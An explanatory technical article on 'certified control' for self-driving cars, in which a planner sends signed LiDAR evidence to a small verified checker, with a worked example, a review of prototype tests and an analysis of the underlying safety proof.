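# Safety certificates for self-driving vehicle actions, checked before execution

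## Planners, run-time monitors and the idea of a certificate

A safety certificate for a self-driving vehicle's action is a proposed action packaged with evidence that it is safe, in a form that a program can check. The vehicle's planning software sends this package to a much smaller program, the checker, which tests the evidence against an argument that engineers fixed when they designed the vehicle. If the evidence passes, the vehicle carries out the action; otherwise it does something more cautious, typically stopping. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the Toyota Research Institute proposed this arrangement under the name "certified control". *Certified Control for Self-Driving Cars* (Jackson, DeCastro and colleagues, 2019), a workshop paper, outlined it, and *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) described it at length, with prototypes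 on a model car.

A company would need to drive some 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence, by road testing alone, that its cars kill fewer people per mile than human drivers, who cause about one death per 100 million miles. This is a RAND Corporation estimate that Jackson and colleagues cite. Any change to the software then undermines the inference from the miles already driven. Proving mathematically that the software is correct avoids this problem but takes a great deal of work. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines, wrote some 200,000 lines of proof and spent 25 to 30 person-years on it. A driving system is far larger, and much of it consists of neural networks. Engineers in other fields have dealt with this difficulty by designing a system so that its safety depends on only a small part, the trusted base, working correctly, and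 by concentrating the proof effort there.

### One driving cycle

A self-driving vehicle repeats the same cycle several times a second. Sensors (cameras, radar, and LiDAR, which measures distances by timing reflected laser pulses) produce raw readings. Perception software turns the readings into a description of the scene, such as the positions of the lane edges and of a van 40 metres ahead moving at 12 metres per second. The planner uses this description to propose what the vehicle does next, usually as a trajectory, which is a path with the time at which the vehicle reaches each point on it. Low-level control software converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands, and the actuators execute them.

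A run-time monitor is any component that checks the planner's proposed actions while the vehicle drives. It sits between the planner and the actuators, so every proposal must pass it to be executed. In the conventional layout, the monitor also receives sensor readings directly, interprets them independently and compares the result with the proposal. Certified control removes this separate interpretation. The planner selects the sensor readings, which reach the monitor inside the certificate, and the monitor, now called a checker, only has to test whether they support the action.

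### Simplex and the Boeing 777

Run-time monitoring is older than self-driving cars. Its best-known general form is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha of the University of Illinois described in 2001. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation from the same university, describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates the principle with sorting. Suppose an engineer has a fast sorting program that is too complex to prove correct, and a slow one, bubble sort, that she has proved correct. She runs the fast program first. A small verified component lets it rearrange the list but never add, delete or alter an item, and a timer limits how long it may run. When it finishes, one pass through the list checks whether the items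 are in order. If they are not, or if time runs out, bubble sort sorts the list, so the output is correct whatever the fast program does.

Control of a moving machine rarely allows such a direct test, because it may be impossible to say whether a given command is correct. Sha instead checks whether the state after the command would still be recoverable. The designer defines a recovery region, the set of states from which the simple, proven controller can still keep the system safe. The complex controller can act freely inside that region, and the simple controller takes over at the boundary. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the simple controller might just brake fully. At a deceleration of 7.5 m/s², a car travelling at 20 m/s needs 20²/(2 × 7.5) ≈ 26.7 metres to stop, so (ignoring reaction time) the simple controller must take over before the gap falls below that distance.

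The Boeing 777 is the usual precedent. Its normal flight controller, written for that aircraft, gives optimised control in a wide range of conditions. Its secondary controller uses the control laws of the older 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years when Sha wrote. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the envelope in which the secondary controller could fly it. A later variant, *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021), replaces the advance proof that the backup is safe with checks at run time. Designers can therefore use backups that work well but are hard to prove safe, including neural networks.

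### Why perception undermines both

Both designs assume that the machine's state is known. That is reasonable for an aircraft, whose instruments measure speed and attitude fairly directly. The braking rule above needs the distance to the obstacle, which a car gets from perception software. If the software misses a lorry standing across the road, the rule computes a comfortable margin to the next detected object and leaves the planner in control.

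Jackson and colleagues conclude that in a Simplex design for a car, the whole perception system belongs to the trusted base. In 2021 they saw little hope of verifying it. Engineers use machine learning for perception because they cannot write down exactly which readings should count as a pedestrian, so a proof has no specification to start from. The proof tools of the time also could not handle networks of the necessary size.

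In *Perception Simplex* (2022), Bansal, Kim and colleagues reviewed the four fatal collisions under automated control for which they could find public investigation reports. In three, the system had not detected the obstacle ahead: a truck, a semi-trailer and a crash attenuator (the cushion in front of a roadside barrier). In the fourth, in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the software kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and eventually ignored her. They add that these lapses did not necessarily cause the crashes.

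### Verifiable, tolerant, sensitive

Jackson and colleagues were at first attracted to the natural fix of giving the monitor a simple perception system of its own, but they gave it up for reasons involving three properties a monitor should have. It should be verifiable, which means small and simple enough for formal proof or exhaustive testing. It should be tolerant, intervening only when the proposed action is a real safety risk, since hard braking on an empty motorway is unacceptable. It should also be sensitive, intervening across the range of conditions in which the action is dangerous, and early enough to prevent an avoidable collision rather than just make it less severe.

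A monitor can easily be perfectly sensitive by never letting the car move, or perfectly tolerant by never intervening. Achieving both seems to require perception good enough to tell dangers from harmless lookalikes, which is probably too complex to verify. For example, automatic emergency braking works from a radar reading of the car in front, but it may brake too late to avoid a crash. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules for safe driving, relies on the car's full perception system, so it can be both tolerant and sensitive, but nobody is likely to verify that entire system.

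Their main example is falling snow. LiDAR pulses bounce off nearby flakes, so the readings contain points just ahead of the car where there is nothing to hit. A monitor that treats every near point as an obstacle will brake in any snowfall. A monitor that brakes only when at least a tenth of the points are near will ignore light snow, and it will also ignore a motorcycle that covers less than a tenth of the view. An algorithm that separates flakes from solid objects would deal with both cases, at the price of the complexity that the designer wanted to keep out. (The paper also faults a 90% threshold for braking too often. This looks like a slip, since a bar that high would make the monitor brake less often than the 10% one.)

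Jackson and colleagues write that the three properties "seem" out of reach together and that a conventional monitor is "unlikely" to have them all. This is an engineering judgement, and the snow example does not prove it. Their LiDAR certificate is a set of points that all lie beyond the stopping distance, close enough together that no obstacle above a certain size fits between them. A conventional monitor could discard every point within the stopping distance and run the same spacing test on the rest. Discarding the points from a motorcycle would leave a gap large enough to fail the test, but discarding those from scattered snowflakes usually would not. Such a monitor would need some extra code to put the raw points in order, but no snow filter.

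Bansal and colleagues come closer to an actual counterexample. Their monitor does its own perception, using a LiDAR algorithm that contains no neural network and makes no attempt to say what an object is, only that something stands at a certain distance. From the geometry of the laser beams they proved how tall an obstacle must be, at each distance, for the algorithm to separate it from the ground. They then derived a speed below which the car can always brake for a stationary obstacle that the main software has missed:

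v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

Here a is the car's deceleration, L the computing delay before it brakes, and D the distance available for stopping. In their simulated car the limit was 17.7 m/s, which corresponds to guaranteed detection of another car's rear end at about 21 metres. When they hid the obstacle from the main software, a car travelling below that speed did as well as one that braked from the first instant. They also ran the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes from a public dataset by the robotaxi company Waymo, in which 7,565 obstacles posed a collision risk. An automatic comparison confirmed that the algorithm detected 7,402 of them. They inspected the other 163 by hand and attributed each to an inaccurate label or to an object that the algorithm had found but split into pieces.

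This amounts to a verified core and good sensitivity in clear weather, but it does not establish tolerance. The dataset test counted only missed obstacles, and the proof does not cover the steps that suppress false alarms. The proof also assumes that every beam returns from the first solid thing it meets, which fails in dust, smoke, fog and rain. Bansal and colleagues allow for part of this by shortening the LiDAR's assumed range, tenfold in haze and a hundredfold in dense fog. Their simulated LiDAR has a range of 100 metres in clear air, so the formula would reduce the safe speed to about 12 m/s in haze and below 4 m/s in dense fog. This adjustment still does not account for the false returns that fog produces. Nobody has yet shown all three properties together in conditions like Jackson's snow, or shown that they are incompatible.

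### Finding and checking

Certified control keeps the sophisticated perception but takes it out of the trusted base. It can do this because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. For example, finding a factor of 39,203 by trying the primes in order takes 45 divisions, while checking the claim that 39,203 = 197 × 199 takes one multiplication. The check works equally well whether the factors came from a clever algorithm, a lucky guess or a buggy program. In a car, the planner does the searching, deciding which LiDAR points are snow and which of the others cover the lane, and the checker verifies the planner's answer.

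Not every answer has a short check. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a program reporting that two networks cannot be matched node for node. Confirming this seems to require trying every possible matching, although some checks give very high confidence without certainty.

Computer scientists had turned the asymmetry into a design method well before anyone applied it to cars. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) surveys algorithms that return, with each output, a witness that a simple checker can use to confirm that particular output is right. One example amounts to asking whether a host can seat guests at two tables so that no two people who dislike each other share a table. An ordinary program answers only yes or no, but a certifying program also returns the seating plan if the answer is yes, or, if the answer is no, a ring containing an odd number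 of guests, each of whom dislikes the next. Neighbours in the ring would have to sit at different tables, so the tables would have to alternate around the ring, which is impossible with an odd number of guests. The person checking doesn't need to know how the program found the ring, or why one always exists when the answer is no.

The checker is usually so much simpler than the program that it is feasible to formally prove the checker correct even when it is not feasible for the program. Rizkallah's *A Simpl Shortest Path Checker Verification* reports such proofs for checkers from LEDA, a library of algorithms. McConnell and colleagues note, however, that when a check fails, either the output is wrong or only the witness is, and the user has to reject the output in both cases. With certified control, a bug in assembling the evidence can therefore cause a false refusal, the rejection of a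 safe action by the car.

Proof-carrying code applies the same division of labour to programs from untrusted sources. Necula and Lee devised it in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996) for code that an operating system admits into its kernel, and Necula worked out the general scheme in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997). The host publishes a safety policy, such as rules about which parts of memory a program may read. A fixed procedure generates a logical formula from the policy and the program's instructions, and a proof of that formula guarantees that the program obeys the policy. The program's producer finds the proof and attaches it. The host generates the formula independently, checks that the attached proof proves it, and can then run the program any number of times without further checks. Tampering with the program or the proof usually makes the check fail. If the check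 still passes, the altered program is safe, so the scheme needs no digital signatures.

### What carries over to driving

Certified control takes the untrusted producer, the rules fixed in advance on the receiving side, and the small checker from these earlier approaches. It also keeps a simple backup from Simplex. The project's web page, MIT CSAIL's *An Interlock for Self Driving Cars*, describes a simpler controller that brings the car to a safe stop when the checker rejects a command.

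Necula's safety proof is self-contained because it depends only on the program's text and the rules of the processor. But whether it is safe to drive ahead depends on what is on the road, which reasoning about the planner's code cannot establish. A certificate for a driving action must therefore contain genuine observations. Certified control uses cryptography for this, which Necula did not need: the sensors are meant to sign their readings so that the planner can select among them but cannot invent any.

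Observations also go stale, so a car needs fresh evidence in every cycle, whereas a host validates a program once and runs it many times. In one of Jackson and colleagues' prototypes, the monitor rejects any camera image more than 0.8 seconds old and orders a stop if no certificate arrives for that long. In that time, a car travelling at 20 m/s covers 16 metres. The last step of the reasoning, from the readings to the state of the road, relies on physics and on assumptions about the surroundings. A LiDAR return is good evidence that nothing solid stood between the sensor and the point of reflection at that moment, but little evidence of what might enter that space a second later.

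### Other meanings of "certificate"

Control theorists use "certificate" to mean a mathematical function. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety certificate as a function h of the system's state such that every state where h ≥ 0 is permitted, and from every such state some choice of controls keeps h ≥ 0. In the braking example, h = d − v²/(2a), where d is the distance to a stationary obstacle, v is the car's speed and a is its deceleration under full braking. This h is at least zero exactly when the car can still stop in time. Under full braking, the gap and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate, so h stays constant. Control barrier functions are one widely used family of such certificates.

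A function of this kind covers all states of a modelled system at once. Engineers construct it from the equations of motion or learn it from data or simulation. Wang and colleagues note in a footnote that by "certificate" they do not mean a witness that can be verified efficiently. While the car drives, a monitor can evaluate h to decide whether to override the planner. The value of d still has to come from perception, because h can supply the reasoning behind the check but not evidence that the obstacle really is 40 metres away.

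In aviation and in law, certification means official approval. Sha mentions an autopilot certified to Level A, the most demanding level of the airborne-software standard DO-178B. The autopilot takes its commands from a flight guidance system that is too complex to be certified above Level C. An authority grants this kind of approval to a product before it enters service, based on documents and tests. A certificate for a driving action covers only one manoeuvre by one vehicle, and the vehicle needs a new certificate in the next cycle.

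## A worked certificate: showing that the road ahead is clear

A certificate in certified control has up to three parts. The first two are the proposed action, such as driving on at the current speed, and sensor readings that the planner has selected and the sensor has signed. Jackson and colleagues also allow for interpretive data, which specify what the checker should infer from the readings. These data might be the curves that the planner classifies as lane edges in a camera image, or the distance ahead that it classifies as clear based on LiDAR points.

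Jackson and colleagues worked out one certificate in full, the LiDAR certificate for continuing straight ahead in a lane that is clear up to the stopping distance. A separate certificate covers where the lane lies. *“Certified Control” Safety Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles* (Richmond, 2020), a master's thesis from the same group, describes the first working version of the LiDAR certificate.

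### What a laser return establishes

If a LiDAR echo comes from 30 metres away, the straight line from the unit to that point contained nothing solid when the pulse travelled along it. A camera pixel can't show this in the same way, because its colour alone does not reveal how far away the surface is. One empty line proves little about a lane three metres wide, but if many such lines cross the lane close together, any large obstacle there would block at least one of them.

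All the evidence in this certificate consists of distant points, which protects the car against a planner that overlooks things. *Certified Perception for Autonomous Cars* (Guajardo, Bryan and colleagues, 2021) gives the rule behind this choice, which is that confidence should come from the presence of readings and never from their absence. If the certificate instead listed nearby objects and the checker treated everywhere else as free, a planner that missed a lorry would leave it off the list and still pass. When the evidence is distant points, a planner that omits readings only leaves a gap in its own case that the road is clear.

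### From 25,000 points to about 70

The group's test car carried a Velodyne Puck, a LiDAR unit that scans about 20 times a second in 16 horizontal rows and produces more than 25,000 points per scan. In snowfall, some of these points lie on snowflakes. Richmond first had the planner look for them with a standard outlier test, deleting any point whose average distance to its nearest neighbours was unusually large. But laser beams spread out as they leave the sensor, so points on distant surfaces are also far apart, and the test is prone to deleting them too.

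She replaced it with a filter that treats a point as snow if it has too few neighbours within a search radius. The radius grows with the point's distance from the sensor to compensate for the fanning out. A flake three metres away usually has few other echoes around it, so the filter deletes it. The points on a wall 30 metres away are widely spaced, but the filter also searches more widely there, so it keeps them. The designer has to choose the minimum number of neighbours and the factor that scales the radius. Richmond chose them by trial on artificial data and concedes this is unsatisfying, since the filter's correctness depends entirely on them.

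The points that survive the filter are still far more than the checker needs, so the planner thins them out. It deletes points nearer than the stopping distance, points outside the lane, and points that add nothing. For this last step it moves along each row from left to right, each time keeping the farthest point that is still within the permitted gap from the previous one. On one recorded scan, thinning reduced the certificate to about 70 points and the checking time on a laptop from 3.3 to 0.6 milliseconds. The planner needed 2.7 milliseconds longer, so the total did not change. The work had just moved from the checker to the planner. An average certificate took up 3 kilobytes. (A 2020 draft by Jackson and colleagues puts the check at tens of milliseconds, which would be uncomfortably close to the 50 milliseconds between scans. It does not explain the difference.)

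Thinning makes the snow filter largely redundant. The planner deletes every point within the stopping distance anyway, whether it lies on a snowflake or a lorry. Beyond that distance, the filter can only delete points that the checker would have accepted. So in the version Richmond describes, the planner could skip the filter and produce a certificate at least as likely to pass.

### The checks

Jackson and colleagues specify the checks exactly. Each point has three coordinates, measured in metres from the scanner: f forward, r to the right and u upward. The certificate arranges the points in rows from top to bottom and gives each row a nominal height h. The checker also takes the stopping distance D, a rectangle representing the lane's cross-section, and three limits: G for the sideways gap between neighbouring points, H for the gap between rows, and W for how far a point may be from its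 row's nominal height.

Neighbouring beams can hit surfaces at very different distances. One beam may hit a van 12 metres ahead while the next just misses the van and hits a wall at 40 metres. The two points are 28 metres apart, although hardly anything could fit between the beams. The checker therefore measures the gap between the beams. It traces each point back along its beam to an upright plane at distance D:

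k = D/f,  r′ = k·r,  u′ = k·u

The beam crossed the plane at r′ to the right and u′ up. A flat plane distorts the angles between beams a little towards its edges, but Richmond considers this slight over the width of one lane. The six checks are then:

- **Forward distance:** f ≥ D for every point.
- **Row height:** u′ differs from the row's height h by at most W, for every point in the row.
- **Row separation:** the heights of neighbouring rows differ by at most H.
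- **Horizontal density:** r′ differs by at most G between neighbouring points in a row.
- **Horizontal spread:** in every row, the first point lies on or beyond the left edge of the lane and the last point on or beyond the right edge.
- **Vertical spread:** the top row is at or above the top edge of the rectangle, and the bottom row is at or below the bottom edge.

If all six hold, then any obstacle in the rectangle that is nearer than D, wider than G and taller than the space between two rows would have blocked one of the beams. In their main text, Jackson and colleagues give a looser rule for horizontal spread, requiring only that the first and last points lie within G of the lane's edges. Richmond's planner deletes the points outside the lane, so it would need this looser rule. Under either rule, no gap inside the lane is wider than G.

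Richmond also considered dividing the cross-section into a grid of circles or squares and requiring one point in each. But a planner could place its points at the far sides of neighbouring circles, leaving a hole larger than any one circle. The grid also has the same spacing horizontally and vertically, although the scanner's points are much denser horizontally.

Jackson and colleagues include the stopping distance, the rectangle and the three limits in the certificate. The checker cannot accept these from the planner without checking them, because with G set to 100 metres, two points per row would be enough to pass. Richmond hard-coded the distance and the lane size on the car.

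The published checks also don't require the number of row heights to match the number of rows. As a result, a certificate passes if it has no points and two claimed heights, one at the top edge of the rectangle and one at the bottom. It satisfies the vertical spread check, and the other five checks have nothing to examine. This is an oversight, because Richmond writes that a certificate without points should fail on spread. Adding a check that the two counts match would fix it.

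### A small example

Take a car with its scanner 0.6 metres above a flat road and a stopping distance D of 10 metres. The rectangle extends 1.5 metres to either side of the scanner and 0.4 metres above and below it. Let G be 0.9 metres, H 0.5 metres and W 0.05 metres. (All these numbers are invented.) The planner sends three rows of five points, at heights of 0.4, 0 and −0.4 metres. This is the middle row:

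| Point | f (m) | r (m) | k = 10/f | r′ (m) | Gap from previous point (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | −3.00 | 0.500 | −1.50 | – |
| 2 | 12 | −0.90 | 0.833 | −0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 40 | 0.00 | 0.250 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.20 | 0.625 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 25 | 3.75 | 0.400 | 1.50 | 0.75 |

Every point in the middle row is at least 10 metres ahead, no gap exceeds 0.9 metres, and the row reaches both edges of the lane. The beams in this row are level, so u′ is zero. The bottom row consists of echoes from the road 15 metres ahead, where u is −0.6. Multiplying by k = 10/15 gives u′ = −0.4, which matches the row's stated height. Beams aimed much lower would hit the road within 10 metres and fail the first check, so the rectangle has to stop some way above the ground. The rows are 0.4 metres apart, which is within the limit. If the top and bottom rows have the same sideways spacing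 as the middle one, the checker accepts the certificate.

Suppose a person half a metre wide is standing 5 metres ahead, covering r = −0.2 to r = 0.3. From the scanner, the person hides twice that width on the plane at 10 metres, from −0.4 to 0.6. The beam that used to reach point 3 now returns from f = 5. If the planner includes this return, the certificate fails on forward distance. If the planner mistakes the person for snow and leaves the return out, the row jumps from −0.75 to 0.75, and the certificate fails on horizontal density because of the 1.5 metre gap. Choosing other points does not help, because the nearest beams that miss the person on either side are at least a metre apart on the plane. The planner could pass only by inventing a point, which the sensor's signatures are meant to prevent. Richmond goes through the same options for a mailbox and reaches the same result.

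A snowflake three metres away, in front of point 3, hides only a few centimetres of the plane. The planner drops the snowflake's echo and uses a neighbouring beam instead, such as one that hits the wall at f = 40 and r = 0.4, which gives r′ = 0.1. The gaps on either side become 0.85 and 0.65 metres, and the row still passes.

The checker would also miss a lamp post 10 centimetres wide and 5 metres ahead. The post hides 20 centimetres of the plane and can stand between the beams of points 3 and 4 without blocking either. If the planner misses it too, the five points in the table still form a valid row, and the checker lets the car continue.

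### Obstacles that can slip through

The size of obstacle that can go unnoticed depends on G and on distance. With one of Richmond's settings, the certificate rules out obstacles at least 3.5 centimetres wide at 3.7 metres, or 90 centimetres wide at 96 metres, which she gives as the stopping distance at 70 miles per hour. Both widths span about half a degree as seen from the scanner. At 96 metres this would rule out a car but not a motorcycle, so she recommends requiring denser points at higher speeds.

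That works sideways, but the scanner's rows are at fixed angles and the planner cannot add more. On a unit with rows two degrees apart, neighbouring rows are 13 centimetres apart at 3.7 metres and 3.4 metres apart at 96 metres. A whole car could fit in the larger gap, so Richmond's claim about ruling out a car holds only for its width. Even at close range, the arm of a car-park barrier can lie between two rows and be missed. Posts and leaning objects can also go undetected, since the certificate only rules out obstacles that are both wide and tall enough.

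LiDAR points also do not show what an object is made of. A paper bag and a falling rock of the same size leave the same gap in the certificate, so the checker rejects it in both cases, although only the rock is dangerous. A shower of small stones may look like snow. Comparing several scans might help, since a bag flutters and a rock falls fast, but the checker checks each certificate separately. Jackson and colleagues reply that such limits weaken the property that the checker guarantees but do not make the guarantee less credible. This seems right as long as one states the property in full. The certificate shows that the lane contains no obstacle above a certain width and height, which is much weaker than showing that the road is clear.

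### Confetti and cables

The group ran the planner and the checker in real time on a one-tenth-scale remote-controlled car. In the first test, they dropped confetti-like paper in front of the car while the nearest real obstacle was far enough away. The planner left the paper out of the certificate, and the checker accepted the certificate. In the second test, they placed plastic cables in front of the car to represent fallen branches and altered the planner so that it wrongly filtered the cables out. The missing points left too wide a gap, so the checker refused the certificate.

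By Jackson and colleagues' own definitions, the confetti test is evidence of tolerance, because the action was safe and the checker did not intervene. The cable test is evidence of sensitivity, because the action was unsafe and the checker stopped it. The 2021 paper swaps these labels, apparently by mistake. Richmond reports the same two tests and assigns the confetti to "honesty", her term for tolerance, and the cables to "soundness", her term for sensitivity.

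The two tests show that the mechanism works, but they give little indication of how often it would fail. Richmond calls them "two data points". Neither she nor Jackson and colleagues report how many runs they made, how often the checker refused a safe action, or how often it missed a real obstacle. The confetti result also depends on the paper, or the snow, being spread fairly evenly. In a white-out, too few beams would get through to fill the rows. Since the planner deletes all near points, the test shows that enough beams passed the confetti but is weak evidence that the filter recognised it.

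The car could not measure its own speed accurately, so the software assumed that it was always travelling at top speed. The stopping distance was therefore constant, and the tests did not show how the check behaves when that distance changes. Jackson and colleagues call the extension to other speeds straightforward. The arithmetic is straightforward, but the checker would also need a speed measurement it can trust. The software on the car also did not yet check signatures.

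### Counting the code

The checker has 32 lines of code, while the software that generates the certificate has 2,162. Of those, 1,325 belong to NumPy, a general library for numerical computing, and 739 to a library for finding a point's nearest neighbours. The group wrote only the remaining 98.

The checker was longer in the 2020 draft, which gives 82 lines for it and 2,231 for the planner's side. That version sorted the points and calculated the height of each row itself. Jackson and colleagues then required the planner to supply the points in order along with the row heights, which also removed Python's built-in sorting function from the trusted base. The checker does not have to confirm the order, because a sequence of points that starts at the left edge of the lane, ends at the right edge and never moves sideways by more than G cannot skip over an obstacle wider than G. The 32 lines are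 a slight variant of the program that ran on the car, but Jackson and colleagues consider the two functionally indistinguishable.

Jackson and colleagues use the ratio to show how much code certified control keeps out of the trusted base, but it exaggerates the saving for this certificate. Most of the planner's 2,162 lines are library code, and the nearest-neighbour library is used for the snow filter, which the certificate doesn't need. A conventional monitor that dropped the near points and applied the same six checks itself would take more than 32 lines, but probably far fewer than 2,000. The saving should be much larger where the planner's output depends on complex perception, such as a neural network that finds lane markings.

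### Trials in simulation

The same group later tested the LiDAR checks in simulation. *Testing certified control for LIDAR and vision perception via physical testing* (Wang, 2020), another MIT thesis, reports that tests on the car and in simulation succeeded "in simple scenarios". Guajardo and colleagues then redesigned the certificate and tried it in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator.

The race-car certificate can justify driving ahead only if nothing at all stands within the stopping distance. This would rule out much ordinary driving in traffic. A car that needs 27 metres to stop, for example, could not follow another car at 25 metres, even if both were moving at the same speed. The certificate of Guajardo and colleagues therefore describes the objects that are present. It groups the LiDAR points into objects, gives each object a velocity, and labels the points that belong to the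 road or pavement. The checker applies five tests:

- The points of one object must form a chain without large gaps.
- They must all move at nearly the same velocity.
- Every cell of a grid covering the view ahead must contain at least one point.
- Points labelled as ground must be at ground level.
- No object may be within the stopping distance, which the checker now calculates from the speeds of both the car and the object.

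The grid test must handle beams that never return, such as those that go into the sky. The race-car certificate doesn't account for them. On an open road with nothing behind the lane, its upper rows would contain no points, so the check would fail even though the road is clear. Guajardo and colleagues count such a beam as a point at infinite distance. This lets the check pass on open roads, but it treats a missing echo as evidence of free space, which is hard to reconcile with their rule about absent readings. A dark or mirror-like surface that returns no detectable echo would also count as free space.

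Guajardo and colleagues tried four scenarios: following a car, approaching a stationary car, a bicycle crossing the road, and two vehicles so close together that the planner did not distinguish them. They give no error rates and describe the outcome only for the bicycle scenario, which is modelled on the fatal collision in Tempe. The planner had correctly separated the bicycle from its surroundings, but the bicycle was too close for the car's speed, and the checker would have ordered emergency braking. This scenario tests the distance calculation, but the software in Tempe failed at an earlier step, when it could not consistently classify what it had detected.

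Guajardo and colleagues name several weaknesses. The checker cannot tell when the planner has split one object into several. If a surface runs almost parallel to the beams, neighbouring points on it can be so far apart that the object seems to have a gap, and the checker rejects the certificate. They regard this as a basic limit of LiDAR, since the readings cannot be used to determine whether the surface is continuous. The tests also do not account for noise or for points the sensor fails to record. MIT CSAIL's project page, last updated in April 2022, describes the work in CARLA as still under way.

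## The fixed safety argument behind the check

When the LiDAR checker accepts a certificate, it has only established that a set of numbers satisfies six conditions. The conclusion that the car may drive on comes from a safety argument that engineers worked out at design time and that the planner cannot alter. Jackson and colleagues describe such an argument as a chain in which each link needs its own justification and all the links together must imply the safety requirement. They want a mathematical proof where one is possible, and expert inspection where a link concerns the physical world. The LiDAR certificate needs four links:

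| Link | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The code accepts only certificates that satisfy the six checks. | Proof about the code |
| If the six checks hold, the beams run too close together for an obstacle above a certain size to fit between them. | Geometric proof |
| The scanner's readings are accurate, so the space along those beams really was empty. | Engineering judgement, backed by tests of the sensor |
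| If no such obstacle stood within the stopping distance, the car can safely drive on until the next certificate. | Arithmetic that rests on judgements about brakes, obstacles and other road users |

Jackson and colleagues proved the first link by hand for their 32-line checker. The second link is purely geometric, so a complete proof should be possible. The last two can't be proved, because they depend on how laser pulses, tyres and pedestrians behave.

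### The line segment lemma

The geometric proof uses a fact about points on a line, which Jackson and colleagues call the line segment lemma. Let x₀, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁ be positions on a line, let L and R be the left and right edges of a stretch of that line, and let δ be the largest permitted gap. Assume three things:

- x₀ ≤ L + δ
- xₙ₋₁ ≥ R − δ
- each position differs from the next by at most δ

Then every interval from s to t that lies between L and R and is longer than δ contains at least one of the positions.

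To prove this, suppose some such interval contains none of the positions. The first position satisfies x₀ ≤ L + δ < s + δ < t and is not in the interval, so it lies to the left of s. By the same reasoning, the last position lies to the right of t. So at some point in the sequence, one position is left of s and the next is right of t. These two differ by more than t − s, and so by more than δ, which contradicts the third assumption.

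In the worked example, δ was the sideways limit G of 0.9 metres, so a row could pass the checks only if it had a point in the one-metre stretch that the person hid.

The published lemma makes the slightly stronger assumption that the first and last positions lie within δ of the edges. The formal check lets them lie any distance outside the lane, so a certificate can pass without satisfying that assumption. The version above also covers such certificates.

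Jackson and colleagues also used Z3, an automated theorem prover, to search for counterexamples, meaning values that satisfy the assumptions but violate the conclusion. It found none for any number of points from 3 to 99. The written proof holds for any number of points, so the limit of 99 is unimportant. But both the proof and the search cover only one dimension.

### From a row to a rectangle

Jackson and colleagues claim that a valid certificate rules out any obstacle in the lane's rectangle that is nearer than D, wider than G and taller than H + W. H is the limit on the gap between rows, and W is the limit on how far a point may be from its row's height. Their proof is just that, by the lemma, such an obstacle would overlap one of the points.

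The height in this claim is too small. It allows for points in one of the two rows straying by W, but points in both rows can stray, in opposite directions. If one row has a nominal height of 0 and all its points lie at −W, and the next has a nominal height of H and all its points lie at H + W, then both rows pass the checks. The empty band between them is H + 2W high. (The paper contains neither this counterexample nor the corrected bound below.)

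In the worked example, H was 0.5 metres and W was 0.05, so the claimed bound is 0.55 metres. Suppose the planner sends four rows with nominal heights of 0.4, 0.25, −0.25 and −0.4 metres. The points in the second row lie at 0.3 and those in the third at −0.3, while those in the outer rows lie at their nominal heights. If the sideways spacing is also small enough, the certificate passes. But a board 0.58 metres tall could fit in the 0.6-metre gap between the middle rows and stretch across the whole lane, just inside the stopping distance, without blocking a beam.

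The correct bound is H + 2W. Suppose an obstacle's outline on the plane contains an upright rectangle wider than G and taller than H + 2W. Removing a strip of height W from both the top and the bottom leaves a rectangle taller than H. By the lemma, applied to the row heights, this smaller rectangle contains the nominal height of some row. Every point in that row lies within W of this height, and therefore between the top and bottom of the original rectangle. By the lemma, applied sideways along the row, one of these points lies inside the original rectangle, so the obstacle would have blocked that beam. This proof needs every stated row height to have a row of points, which the published checks do not require.

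A designer can fix the argument by stating the larger bound or reducing H by W. A five-centimetre error would rarely matter on the road, but neither of the group's formal checks could have caught it. The code proof takes the specification as given, and Z3 only checked points on a line.

### The space that the beams cover

The phrase "in the rectangle" also needs care, because Jackson and colleagues define the rectangle's edges at distance D. All the beams start at the scanner, so together they cover a pyramid with its tip at the scanner and the rectangle as its base. In the worked example, the base is 3 metres wide and 10 metres away, so the pyramid is only 1.5 metres wide at 5 metres, which is narrower than most cars.

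For example, a crate one metre wide and one metre tall might stand 5 metres ahead, covering r = 0.8 to r = 1.8. A car 1.8 metres wide, with its scanner in the middle, would clip it. On the plane at 10 metres, the crate hides the stretch from 1.6 to 3.6 metres, which is entirely outside the rectangle, so the certificate can pass.

If the car has been driving towards the crate for some time, an earlier certificate would have failed, because when the crate was just under 10 metres away it hid the stretch from about 0.8 to 1.8 metres, leaving too wide a gap at the edge of the lane. That earlier failure does not help a car that starts from rest in front of the crate, or one that meets an obstacle entering from the side. A rectangle 6 metres wide would cover the full lane from 5 metres onwards, but then a vehicle parked beside the lane would block some of the required beams and cause a false refusal.

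### Premises outside the proof

John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, proposed a way of writing safety arguments that separates the proof from what it takes for granted. Rushby (2008), in *Runtime Certification*, gives the form

A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R

which means that the assumptions A₁ to Aₙ and the design S together prove the claim R. Engineers can then ask of each assumption what supports it, when it might fail and what would happen if it did. For the LiDAR certificate, R might be that the car will not hit a large obstacle in its lane. The assumptions concern the brakes, the scanner, the choice of obstacle size and the surroundings. None of them appears in the certificate, so if one becomes false, the checker goes on accepting the same certificates as before.

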